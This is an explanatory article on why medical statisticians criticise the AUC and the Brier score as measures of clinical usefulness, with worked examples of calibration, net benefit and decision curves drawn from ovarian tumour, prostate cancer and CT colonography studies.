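# Why the area under the ROC curve and the Brier score are criticised as clinical decision metrics

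## From a predicted risk to a treatment decision: AUC, the Brier score and net benefit

A clinical prediction model uses information about a patient, such as age, blood results or a scan, to estimate the probability that the patient has or will develop a condition. Doctors use these probabilities to help decide who gets a biopsy, a drug or an operation. Before a model is used in a clinic, researchers test it on patients whose outcomes they already know and tend to summarise its performance in one or two numbers. The most common is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well the model ranks patients with the condition above patients without it. Another is the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities.

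Some medical statisticians object that neither the AUC nor the Brier score shows whether patients would be better off if doctors used the model. A missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy do very different amounts of harm, but an analyst can compute either metric without stating how different. These critics prefer net benefit, which requires the analyst to specify the relative harm. Defenders of the AUC and the Brier score answer that each addresses a legitimate question, and that both are averages of decision losses under certain assumptions.

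### Four outcomes and a threshold

ADNEX is a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced cancer surgery and a more conservative operation. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, examine its results in 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition, usually written π) was therefore 49%.

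A probability doesn't pick an operation. Someone has to fix a decision threshold, the predicted risk at or above which a patient gets the intervention. (The literature says "treat" for any intervention, including a further test.) At the threshold of 10% that experts often recommend for ADNEX, the women fell into four groups:

- 414 true positives, who had a malignant tumour and a predicted risk of at least 10%
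- 20 false negatives, who had a malignant tumour and a predicted risk below 10%
- 164 false positives, who had a benign tumour and a predicted risk of at least 10%
- 296 true negatives, who had a benign tumour and a predicted risk below 10%

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. A higher threshold would spare more women with benign tumours an unnecessary operation but would miss more cancers.

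### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity at every possible threshold. It plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against 1 − specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags, on the horizontal axis. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a model that ranks patients at random, whose curve follows the diagonal, and 1 for a model that ranks them perfectly.

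The name "receiver operating characteristic" (ROC) comes from engineering. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace the idea to wartime work on detecting signals in noise and the plot to post-war research on radar. Psychologists then used it to study perception, and radiologists adopted it from them because spotting a blurry tumour on an X-ray is a similar detection problem. Machine learning adopted it from medicine around 1989.

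The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting a tie as half. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, using one reader's ratings of CT scans from 109 neurological patients. The reader had rated the scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 51 abnormal and 58 normal cases make 2,958 possible pairs of one abnormal and one normal case. The ratings put 2,642 of these pairs in the right order, counting ties as halves, which is a proportion of 0.893. The area under the reader's ROC curve, with its points joined by straight lines, is also 0.893.

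The AUC for ADNEX was 0.91. If a surgeon picked one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour at random, the model would give the woman with the malignant tumour the higher risk about 91% of the time. This ability to rank is called discrimination, and it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would not change the AUC, even though no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

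### Calibration, the Brier score and proper measures

The division by 100 destroys calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, then among patients to whom it assigns a risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 have the condition. Van Calster and colleagues call this "moderate" calibration, the third of four increasingly strict levels. At the first level, the average predicted risk equals the prevalence. At the second, the risks are also neither too spread out nor too bunched together. At the fourth, the risks are correct for every combination of patient characteristics, which no real model achieves. ADNEX did not reach even the first level in these 894 women, who had 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of its predicted risks.

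The Brier score reflects both discrimination and calibration. It is the average, over all patients, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the patient has the condition, 0 if not), so lower is better. Brier (1950) introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* as a way to grade weather forecasters. He worried that a bad grading scheme tempts forecasters to "hedge", or announce something other than what they believe, to get a better score. The squared error was meant to remove that temptation.

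It does so for a reason that takes one line to check. Suppose a patient's true risk is q and the model states p. The expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The model's prediction does not affect the first term on the right. The second is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so only the true probability gives the lowest expected score. If a patient's true risk is 20%, the expected score is 0.16 for a prediction of 20%, 0.20 for 0% and 0.25 for 50%. Absolute error lacks this property. For the same patient, the expected absolute error is 0.20 for a prediction of 0% and 0.32 for the true risk of 20%, so a model would score better by giving every such patient a risk of 0%.

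Statisticians call a measure proper if no prediction can achieve a better expected value than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if only the true probabilities achieve that value. The Brier score is strictly proper, while absolute error is improper. AUC is proper but not strictly so, because any scores that rank patients in the same order as the true risks do equally well.

The size of a Brier score means little without the prevalence. A model that gives every patient the same risk, equal to the prevalence, scores π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when half the patients have the condition and 0.16 when a fifth do. For that reason some papers report a scaled version, 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to this baseline. (Older papers can confuse on another count. Brier added up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so the original scale runs from 0 to 2, and its values are twice those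 that medical papers report.)

Brier also recorded a complaint that meteorologists were already making about scoring in general, that the forecasts with the best scores "may not be the most useful forecasts". Critics still make roughly the same complaint seventy-odd years later.

### Why the best threshold equals the cost proportion

Usefulness depends on what happens to patients, so measuring it requires weighing the harms of the two kinds of error. The harm of a false positive is how much worse off a patient without the condition is for having had the treatment. The harm of a false negative is how much worse off a patient with the condition is for having gone without it. Only the ratio of these harms matters for the decision, and it is conveniently expressed through the cost proportion, c, which is the harm of a false positive divided by the sum of the two harms. If the harms are scaled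 to add up to 1, the harm of a false positive is c and that of a false negative is 1 − c.

Now take a patient whose risk really is p. If the doctor treats, the chance of an unnecessary treatment is 1 − p and the expected harm is (1 − p)c. If the doctor does not treat, the expected harm is p(1 − c). Treating is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

p(1 − c) ≥ (1 − p)c.

The term pc cancels from both sides, leaving p ≥ c, so the best threshold is the cost proportion c. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, give the same derivation using the profit P from treating a patient who has the disease and the loss L from treating one who does not. Their threshold, L/(L + P), equals c.

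The result can also be used in reverse, to work out the ratio of harms from the treatment threshold, and this is how medical statisticians mostly use it. A doctor who treats at a risk of 5% and above implicitly judges a missed case to be 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. At a threshold of 10% the ratio is 9 to 1, and at 20% it is 4 to 1. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) explains the 20% case in terms of a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy.

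Many doctors can say how many patients they would be willing to treat, or biopsy, to find one true case, though few think in cost proportions. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, imagine a urologist who would do at most 10 prostate biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. Finding one cancer is therefore worth nine unnecessary biopsies, which gives a risk threshold of 10%. The urologist would not biopsy anyone with a risk under 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and would not expect many patients to refuse a biopsy at a risk above 20%. Opinions vary more for ADNEX, for which clinicians from several countries named thresholds from 5% to 40%.

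Sometimes the risk threshold for treatment follows from the treatment's benefits and harms. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, consider a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of the people who take it a serious side effect, about as bad as a heart attack. For a patient at 10% risk, the drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by one percentage point and adds a 1% risk of the side effect, so 10% is the break-even threshold. A more effective drug would justify treating people at lower risk. If it cut the risk of a heart attack by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

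All of this assumes that a predicted risk of 10% means a true risk of 10%. When it doesn't, the best cut-off is the predicted risk at which the true risk equals c. For the ADNEX model, if a missed cancer is counted as nine times as bad as an unnecessary advanced operation, the threshold should be 10%, but Van Calster and colleagues found that a cut-off of 6% gave the lowest total harm in their data. One would expect a cut-off below 10% if the model underestimated risk.

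### Expected loss and net benefit

To grade a model rather than a single decision, add up the harm over everyone. Write TP, FP and FN for the true positives, false positives and false negatives as shares of all patients, when doctors treat at threshold c. The expected loss is

R(c) = c × FP + (1 − c) × FN.

A perfect model has an expected loss of zero. Flores and colleagues, who call this quantity regret, use it to derive the best threshold a second time, from the side of the whole population. Imagine raising the cut-off past some score τ by a hair. The patients with scores of about τ go from treated to untreated. Each one without the condition saves c, and each one with it costs 1 − c. At the best cut-off the savings and the costs balance:

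c(1 − π)f₀(τ) = (1 − c)πf₁(τ),

where f₀ and f₁ are the densities of the scores among patients without and with the condition. Rearranged, this equation requires that a share c of the patients who score τ have the condition. In a calibrated model that share is τ, so τ = c again.

Net benefit is the same bookkeeping in a different currency. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, were looking for a way to judge a model by its clinical consequences without having to collect anything beyond the data set on which researchers test it. Their starting point was that the threshold at which a patient would accept treatment already reveals how the patient weighs the two errors. From this they obtained

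NB(c) = TP − FP × c/(1 − c).

The factor c/(1 − c) is the odds of the threshold, and it sets the weight of a false positive relative to a true positive. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel one true positive. Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so a value of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 cases in every 100 patients with no false positives. Rousson and Zumbrunn note that the philosopher C. S. Peirce had defined the same quantity long before, as the average profit per prediction.

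The 2016 paper by Vickers and colleagues illustrates this exchange with a small example. Of 100 men with raised levels of prostate-specific antigen, 25 have high-grade cancer. A new marker is positive in 72 men, of whom 22 have the cancer. Compared with a biopsy for every man, using the marker would spare 25 men a needless biopsy and miss three cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine needless biopsies, the three missed cancers count as much as 27, so using the marker is slightly worse than a biopsy for every man. Its net benefit is accordingly lower, at 0.164 compared with 0.167.

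The link between net benefit and expected loss takes two steps. Every patient with the condition is either a true positive or a false negative, so FN = π − TP. Putting this into R(c) gives

R(c) = (1 − c)π − (1 − c)TP + c × FP,

and dividing by 1 − c gives R(c)/(1 − c) = π − NB(c), or

NB(c) = π − R(c)/(1 − c).

So at any one threshold, in one population, the model with the lower expected loss always has the higher net benefit, and the choice of which measure to report is only a choice of units. Averaging over several thresholds weights them differently for the two measures, because the divisor 1 − c changes with the threshold. The formula also shows that net benefit can't exceed the prevalence, which it reaches only when R(c) is zero.

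Like AUC, net benefit is proper but not strictly proper. At a threshold of 10%, net benefit is the same whether a patient whose true risk is 30% gets a prediction of 30% or 90%, because the doctor treats either way.

There is a trap in the notation. Some papers write the formula with "TPR" and "FPR", abbreviations that normally stand for the true positive rate (sensitivity) and the false positive rate (1 − specificity). In the net benefit formula they have to mean shares of all patients. Anyone starting from sensitivity and specificity must bring in the prevalence:

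NB(c) = sensitivity × π − (1 − specificity) × (1 − π) × c/(1 − c).

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold c over the range that doctors consider reasonable. It also shows two strategies that need no model. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero at every threshold. Treating everyone has a net benefit of π − (1 − π) × c/(1 − c), which starts at the prevalence π and falls as the threshold rises, reaching zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. A model is worth using at a given threshold only if its curve lies above both. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX has a net benefit of 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.44, compared with 0.43 for advanced surgery for every woman.

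Vickers and Elkin first drew these curves for a decision in prostate surgery, which *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* describes in more detail. Prostate cancer sometimes invades the seminal vesicles, but a pathologist can confirm this only after the operation, so the surgeon has to use a predicted probability to decide whether to remove them. Leaving the tips of the vesicles in place helps to preserve continence, but any cancer left behind risks a recurrence.

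### Two tests with the same AUC

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) give a simple example in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. A surgeon removing a cancer must decide whether to remove the nearby lymph nodes too. The cancer has spread to these nodes in 20% of patients. Removing them is a fairly benign procedure, whereas missing the spread means the cancer comes back. Two yes/no tests for spread are available. Test A has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and Test B has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%.

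The two tests have the same AUC. For test A, a random patient with spread tests positive and a random patient without it tests negative in 0.95 × 0.50 = 47.5% of pairs. In another 50% of pairs both patients get the same result, and each of these ties counts as half, so the AUC is 0.475 + 0.25 = 0.725. The AUC of a yes/no test is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so it is also 0.725 for test B, which has the same two values swapped.

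Out of 1,000 patients, 200 have spread and 800 do not. Test A finds 190 of the 200 and flags 400 of the 800. Test B finds 100 and flags 40. At a threshold of 5%, where 19 unnecessary dissections weigh as much as one missed case, the net benefit of A is 0.190 − 0.400/19 = 0.1689 and that of B is 0.100 − 0.040/19 = 0.0979. The route through expected loss leads to the same place. For test A, R(0.05) = 0.05 × 0.400 + 0.95 × 0.010 = 0.0295, and 0.20 − 0.0295/0.95 = 0.1689. (Someone who read "TPR" as sensitivity would get 0.95 − 0.50/19 = 0.92, which is impossible when the prevalence is 0.20.)

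| Strategy | True positives per 1,000 | False positives per 1,000 | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 190 | 400 | 0.1689 | 0.1456 | 0.0900 |
| Test B | 100 | 40 | 0.0979 | 0.0956 | 0.0900 |
| Treat everyone | 200 | 800 | 0.1579 | 0.1111 | 0.0000 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

At a threshold of 5%, test A's net benefit exceeds test B's by the equivalent of 71 true positives per 1,000 patients, but exceeds that of operating on everyone by only 11. Test B does worse than operating on everyone, so a surgeon with this threshold would do better to ignore its results. AUC does not distinguish between the two tests, and the Brier score ranks B higher.

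At 20% the tests tie, and the reason is more general than the example. Test A finds 90 more cases than test B and flags 360 more patients who have no spread. At a threshold of 20%, four false positives cancel one true positive, and 360/4 is exactly 90. For any test, when the threshold equals the prevalence the odds of the threshold are π/(1 − π), the factor 1 − π cancels in the formula, and

NB(π) = π × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

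Here that is 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09 for both tests. The term in brackets is the Youden index, which gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity. Two yes/no tests with the same AUC always have the same Youden index, so they tie at this threshold.

When the threshold differs from the prevalence, a point of sensitivity and a point of specificity are no longer worth the same. Rousson and Zumbrunn show that, for prevalence π and threshold c, the best operating point on a smooth ROC curve is where its slope equals [(1 − π)/π] × [c/(1 − c)]. The slope is the number of points of sensitivity that a doctor should demand for giving up one point of specificity. With a prevalence of 20%, it is 1 at a threshold of 20% and 4/19, or about 0.21, at a threshold of 5%. Moving from test B to test A gains 45 points of sensitivity and loses 45 points of specificity.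 That gain is far more than the surgeon with a 5% threshold needs to justify the loss, but it is too small for anyone whose threshold is above 20%.

A test is worth using only if the surgeon's threshold lies between the patient's risk of spread after a negative result and the risk after a positive one. For test A, these risks are 10/410, or 2.4%, and 190/590, or 32%. If the threshold is below 2.4%, even patients with a negative result should have their nodes out, so the test is pointless. If it is above 32%, not even a positive result justifies the dissection. For test B, the risks are 12% after a negative result and 71% after a positive one. The two tests tie at a threshold of 20%, so the decision curve favours treating everyone below 2.4%, using test A from 2.4% to 20%, using test B from 20% to 71%, and treating no one above 71%.

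## The case that AUC does not measure clinical usefulness

Tests A and B have the same AUC, but test A benefits patients much more at a 5% threshold. Critics of AUC find such cases unsurprising because of the inputs used to calculate it.

### Prevalence and the harm of errors

AUC is calculated by comparing patients who have the condition with patients who don't, one pair at a time, so it does not depend on how common the condition is. In the ADNEX data, where 49% of the tumours were malignant, a 10% threshold led to 0.4 needless operations for each cancer found. In a clinic where only 5% of tumours were malignant, but predicted risks were distributed the same way among women with cancer and among women without it, the AUC would still be 0.91. Surgeons using the same threshold there would find 48 cancers among 1,000 women and operate needlessly on 339 women, about seven for each cancer. Halligan,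 Altman and Mallett (2015), in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, remark that pairing one abnormal patient with one normal patient implicitly suggests a prevalence of 50%.

AUC also does not account for the relative harms of false positives and missed cancers. Halligan and his co-authors cite a survey in which women would accept 500 false-positive mammograms in exchange for one more detected cancer. In a study of bowel cancer screening, patients and health professionals would accept 2,250 false positives for one more detected cancer. The AUC calculated from a given set of scans is the same whether one considers a missed cancer far worse than a false positive or equally bad.

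AUC gives a point of sensitivity and a point of specificity equal weight only where the slope of the ROC curve is 1. Elsewhere, their relative weight depends on the shape of the curve, which has nothing to do with what happens to patients. The statistician David Hand starts from this dependence on the curve's shape in a separate argument.

Some statisticians consider it a strength that AUC does not change with prevalence, because it describes the test itself and researchers can consider the setting later. Halligan and colleagues accept this argument for tests at an early stage of development, but not for tests that are ready for the clinic, because by then researchers can find out the prevalence and have at least some idea of the harms.

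### Thresholds at which nobody would act

AUC equals the average sensitivity over every specificity from 0 to 100%, but doctors work in a much narrower range. The urologist in the earlier example would consider thresholds from 5% to 20% for a prostate biopsy. A model's ability to separate men at 60% risk from men at 80% risk would raise its AUC but could not change any decision, since both groups would have the biopsy.

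This matters most when two ROC curves cross. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and two models each sort the patients into three risk groups. Both models are calibrated, so each group's predicted risk equals the share of its members who have the condition.

| Model | Risk group | With the condition | Without the condition | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-in model | High | 120 | 40 | 75% |
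| | Middle | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| | Low | 40 | 600 | 6% |
| Rule-out model | High | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| | Middle | 112 | 280 | 29% |
| | Low | 8 | 400 | 2% |

The rule-in model is good at finding patients who probably have the condition, and the rule-out model is good at finding patients who almost certainly don't. With straight lines joining the points of each ROC curve, the AUC is 0.83 for the rule-in model and 0.76 for the rule-out model. The curves cross at a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 57%. The rule-in model's curve is higher at specificities above 57%, where the area between the curves is 0.099, and lower at specificities below 57%, where the area is 0.027. The rule-in model's AUC is larger by the difference between those two areas.

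Suppose also that the treatment is mild, so doctors want to treat anyone whose risk is above a threshold between 5% and 10%. With the rule-out model, they treat the high and middle groups, which include 192 of the 200 cases and 400 other patients. With the rule-in model and a threshold of 10%, they treat 160 cases and 200 others. At a threshold of 5%, the rule-in model does not help, because even its low-risk group is above the threshold, so doctors treat everyone.

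| Strategy | AUC | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-in model | 0.83 | 0.1579 | 0.1378 | 0.1100 |
| Rule-out model | 0.76 | 0.1709 | 0.1476 | 0.0920 |
| Treat everyone | 0.50 | 0.1579 | 0.1111 | 0.0000 |

The model with the smaller AUC is better throughout the range of thresholds that matters. At a 10% threshold, its advantage is equivalent to about 10 more true positives per 1,000 patients. Switching to it from the rule-in model gains 16 points of sensitivity and loses 25 points of specificity, or 0.64 points gained for each point lost. By the slope rule, at a 10% threshold and 20% prevalence, the switch is worthwhile if it gains at least 0.44 points for each point lost. The rule-in model is better only at thresholds above about 14%.

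*Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* points out that when a treatment is risky, a model with few false positives may be the best choice despite a lower AUC.

This objection applies only when the two models' ROC curves cross. If one curve is above the other everywhere, that model has the larger AUC, and doctors who choose their cut-offs well will do at least as well with it, whatever the harms and the prevalence.

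### Good ranking with the wrong risks

Dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91 but reduce the net benefit to zero. Milder versions of this problem occur in practice.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models that predict ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2 and a version of the older Framingham model, using the records of 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. Framingham was very slightly better at ranking patients, with an AUC of 0.776 compared with 0.771 for QRISK2, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206. Vickers and colleagues mention another British validation of QRISK and Framingham, in which Framingham's net benefit at one widely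 used cut-off was zero or negative, meaning that patients would have been no worse off if doctors had treated nobody.

Miscalibration is often fairly easy to repair by rescaling the risks on local data, whereas a model that ranks patients badly needs better predictors. This is a good reason to look at AUC while developing a model. AUC is less useful to a doctor using the published version of Framingham, because it does not show that a predicted risk of 20% is too high.

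### What counts as a good AUC

Researchers still often grade models by their AUC. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for arteriovenous fistula dysfunction*, on a complication of the blood-vessel access used in dialysis, treats values above 0.75 as a sign of higher clinical value and values from 0.60 to 0.75 as potentially useful for some decisions. Critics hold that no such scale can exist, and Van Calster and colleagues say that there is no AUC above which a model can be called useful. The rule-in model above, with an AUC of 0.83, is useless at a threshold of 5%, where test A is worth using despite its lower AUC of 0.725.

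Researchers label AUC values inconsistently. Van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, notes that they may call an AUC between 0.6 and 0.8 poor, moderate, fair or good, with no clear rationale. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, worry about the incentive such labels create. If 0.7 is "good", a researcher whose model reaches 0.69 has a reason to reanalyse the data until the AUC improves.

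Even perfectly accurate risks do not guarantee a high AUC. In a simulation, van Dalen gave each of 100,000 imaginary people a true risk, let chance decide who had the event, and then used the true risks as the predictions. With risks in a bell-shaped distribution around 50%, the AUC was only 0.67. With most people near 0% or 100%, it was 0.93. In between is a case that one can check by hand. If the true risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their density is 2p among people who have the event and 2(1 − p) among people who don't, and the share of the second group with a risk below p is 2p − p². So

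AUC = ∫₀¹ 2p(2p − p²) dp = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6,

or about 0.83, as in the simulation. In all the scenarios, acting on the true risks did better than treating everyone or no one.

Van Dalen goes too far in adding that, for the bell-shaped population, tools with a higher AUC must be increasingly inaccurate. That would follow only if new information could never widen the spread of predicted risks. Suppose a blood test splits a group of people at 50% risk into half at 20% and half at 80%. The AUC rises, the predicted risks are still calibrated, and doctors can make better decisions. A low AUC may therefore mean that the available predictors contain little information about risk, which is worth knowing even though it doesn't show whether they contain enough to be clinically useful.

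### Two prostate cancer calculators

In one real case, a doctor would have struggled to choose between two prostate cancer risk calculators using the usual statistics. *Prospective multi-institutional study evaluating the performance of prostate cancer risk calculators* (Nam, Kattan and colleagues, 2011) tested both on 2,130 men who had a biopsy at one of five centres. Of these men, 867 (41%) had cancer, and 403 (19% of all the men) had aggressive cancer. The Sunnybrook calculator, developed in Toronto, had an AUC of 0.67 for any cancer, compared with 0.61 for a calculator based on the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial (PCPT). For aggressive cancer, the AUCs were 0.72 and 0.67.

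Sunnybrook ranked patients better, but it was somewhat miscalibrated and tended to overestimate the risk of aggressive cancer. Neither AUC nor a calibration plot can show whether this cancelled out its better ranking, or whether an AUC of 0.61 was high enough to make the PCPT calculator worth using.

The Sunnybrook calculator had a higher net benefit than the PCPT calculator at thresholds above 30% for any cancer and above 15% for aggressive cancer. Below 30%, Nam and colleagues found that neither calculator added clinical benefit, so a urologist could do as well by biopsying every man. Few men would require a 30% chance of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy, so for most men it made sense to use neither calculator.

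This standard is hard to meet. As with tests A and B, a model is better than treating everyone only if the patients it spares have a risk below the threshold. To be worth using at a threshold of 10%, a calculator would have to identify a group in which fewer than 10% of men had cancer, from a population in which 41% did.

This example is weaker evidence against AUC than it may seem, because the calculator with the higher AUC also had the higher net benefit wherever the two differed in a way that mattered. AUC did not show that the better calculator was still not good enough. Poor ranking was presumably a large part of why it fell short, since Nam and colleagues concluded that researchers should try to improve the calculators' AUCs.

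### Computer-assisted CT colonography

Halligan, Altman and Mallett draw on their own experience of a study in which they had to use AUC. Radiologists use CT colonography, a scan of the colon, to search for polyps, the growths from which bowel cancer develops. The study tested whether radiologists do better with computer-assisted detection, software that points out possible polyps. Ten radiologists each read the scans of 107 patients, 60 of whom had polyps. They read every scan twice, once with the software and once without, at least two months apart. AUC was the primary outcome because the US Food and Drug Administration strongly favoured it as the measure for licensing such software.

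A radiologist normally reports a polyp or doesn't, but an ROC curve needs a graded score. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) describes the problems that arose when researchers asked radiologists to give each finding a confidence score from 1 to 100, with scores below 25 for things that were probably not polyps. A normal colon contains so many harmless irregularities that scoring them all was impracticable, and radiologists tended to be confident when they thought they saw a polyp. The study's statisticians assigned a zero to patients in whom a radiologist had scored nothing.

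The scores formed two clusters, a spike at zero and a spread of higher values, whereas the standard software assumes that a transformation can turn the scores into a bell curve. Only patients with scores above zero affected the shape of the ROC curve, and they made up just 15% to 47% of the 107 patients, depending on the radiologist.

False positives were also rare. Without the software, the median radiologist reported them in only two patients, so all the observed points were in the lower left corner of the plot and the rest of the curve was extrapolated. One radiologist's AUC was 0.74 when calculated without fitting a curve, and 0.92 and 0.95 with two curve-fitting methods. These gaps are larger than the difference of about 0.07 that published comparisons of tests typically find.

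Another radiologist had two false positives, with confidence scores of 40 and 50. Changing both scores to 70 raised the fitted AUC from 0.84 to 0.96. Giving false positives higher scores cannot improve the ranking, so the increase must have come from the curve fitting.

Mallett and colleagues then compared the change in AUC with the change in sensitivity and specificity for five of the radiologists, whom they had picked because their results illustrated the problems. The last two columns of this table apply the net benefit formula that Halligan and colleagues propose, which is

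change in sensitivity + change in specificity × (1/W) × (1 − π)/π.

W is the number of false positives that are as bad as one missed case. The formula equals the change in ordinary net benefit divided by the prevalence when W = (1 − c)/c, where c is the threshold. The calculations use W = 3, which corresponds to a threshold of 25%.

| Radiologist | Sensitivity with the software (points) | Specificity with the software (points) | AUC with the software | Net benefit, 56% prevalence (points) | Net benefit, 10% prevalence (points) |
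|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +4 | Higher | +1 | +12 |
| 2 | +21 | −15 | Lower | +17 | −24 |
| 3 | +22 | −11 | Lower | +19 | −11 |
| 4 | +13 | −4 | Lower | +12 | +1 |
| 5 | +21 | −8 | Higher | +19 | −3 |

At the study's prevalence of 56%, the software helped radiologists 2, 3 and 4 find many more patients with polyps with a modest increase in false positives, but their AUCs fell. Radiologist 1 found no more patients with polyps but had one of the largest increases in AUC. If only 10% of patients had polyps, the same software would have made radiologists 2 and 3 clearly worse, and radiologist 1 would have gained most. Whether the software helps therefore depends on prevalence and on W, and the AUC includes neither. Nobody can call the AUC results perverse without choosing values for both.

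In a second study, 16 radiologists read the scans of 112 patients, 56 of whom had polyps. This time the researchers used net benefit, with W = 3 on the advice of clinical colleagues. The software's net benefit was 6.2% (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 9.3%), equivalent to finding polyps in 6 more of every 100 patients who have them, with no extra false positives. Halligan and colleagues now think this was an underestimate, because later research put W far higher. A higher W reduces the penalty for lost specificity, but it also strengthens the case for skipping the scan and sending everyone for a colonoscopy. The formula leaves out that option because it compares only the two ways of reading the scans.

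Some supporters of AUC argue from the same data that the software may only have made radiologists more willing to report a polyp. That would move them along the same ROC curve, which they could have done without the software. Mallett and colleagues reply that a microscope also changes the threshold at which people can detect abnormal cells, and no one dismisses that as irrelevant. The analogy isn't quite fair, since a microscope also lets people distinguish cells that they otherwise couldn't. Still, if radiologists find more polyps in practice with the software, patients benefit whichever explanation is right.

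The problems with missing scores and extrapolated curves mostly don't carry over to prediction models, because a model such as ADNEX calculates a risk for every patient and researchers can compute its AUC directly from the ranks. In both cases, though, the AUC doesn't account for prevalence or harms.

### When a useful marker barely changes the AUC

AUC is also criticised as too insensitive. Adding a new marker that is strongly associated with the disease to an existing model can raise the AUC by only 0.01 or 0.02. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* describes this as a paradox that prompted a search for new measures, and says it is most noticeable when the original model already has a high AUC.

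A strong association often makes little difference to prediction, contrary to the assumption behind the complaint. Suppose a marker is present in 25% of patients with a disease and 10% of patients without it. The odds of disease are three times as high in people with the marker (an odds ratio of 3), which many epidemiologists would consider a strong association. But three quarters of patients with the disease don't have the marker, and its AUC as a test on its own is only (0.25 + 0.90)/2 = 0.575. If 10% of patients have the disease, the risk is 22% with the marker and 8.5% without it. Doctors whose decision threshold lies outside that range would treat both groups alike, so the marker would not help them. The AUC is low because patients with and without the disease overlap considerably, which isn't obvious from the odds ratio.

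Sometimes a tiny increase in AUC does reflect little gain in clinical usefulness. *Longitudinal trajectory characteristics of the erythropoietin resistance index* concerns a measure of how poorly dialysis patients respond to a drug for anaemia. Adding the index to a model that predicts death raised the AUC from 0.751 to 0.753 and hardly changed net benefit.

In other cases a small increase is worth having. Baker, Schuit and colleagues (2014), in *How to interpret a small increase in AUC*, studied women in labour who might need an unplanned operative delivery, and who could choose an early caesarean section to avoid its greater complications. Adding measurements taken during labour to a model based on earlier information raised the AUC by 0.02. Over a range of thresholds, the increase in net benefit was equivalent to one more correct prediction for every 68 to 124 women from whom the extra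 data were collected. Baker and colleagues judged this worthwhile because collecting the data was non-invasive. The same increase in AUC would probably not have justified collecting the data if that had required a biopsy.

AUC also leaves out the cost of obtaining a marker. *Decision curve analysis for quantifying the additional benefit of a new marker (2022)*, from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, considers whether to add cholesterol to a model that uses age and sex to decide which patients with chest pain need cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test for heart disease. At a risk threshold of 15%, doctors would have to use the cholesterol model on more than 300 patients to avoid one catheterisation. That is acceptable for a cheap blood test that most patients have had anyway, but it would not be if each patient needed an MRI scan. At a threshold of 30%, the number falls to about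 25.

A change in AUC can still have some clinical meaning. *Simple Decision-Analytic Functions of the AUC* (Baker, 2018) uses AUC to estimate the smallest number of patients from whom doctors would have to collect a marker for each correct prediction. If even that minimum is unacceptable, researchers can drop the marker without a full decision analysis. They still have to decide what number is acceptable on grounds other than the AUC.

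## The argument that AUC applies different error costs to different models

The balance AUC strikes between sensitivity and specificity depends on the shape of the ROC curve, which differs between models. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) builds on this to show that AUC is equivalent to an average of decision losses over a range of cost proportions, and that the weight on each cost proportion changes from model to model. Comparing two models by AUC is then like comparing one person's height in inches with another's in centimetres. How much worse it is to miss a cancer than to operate needlessly depends on the cancer and the operation, so it must be the same whichever model calculated the risk.

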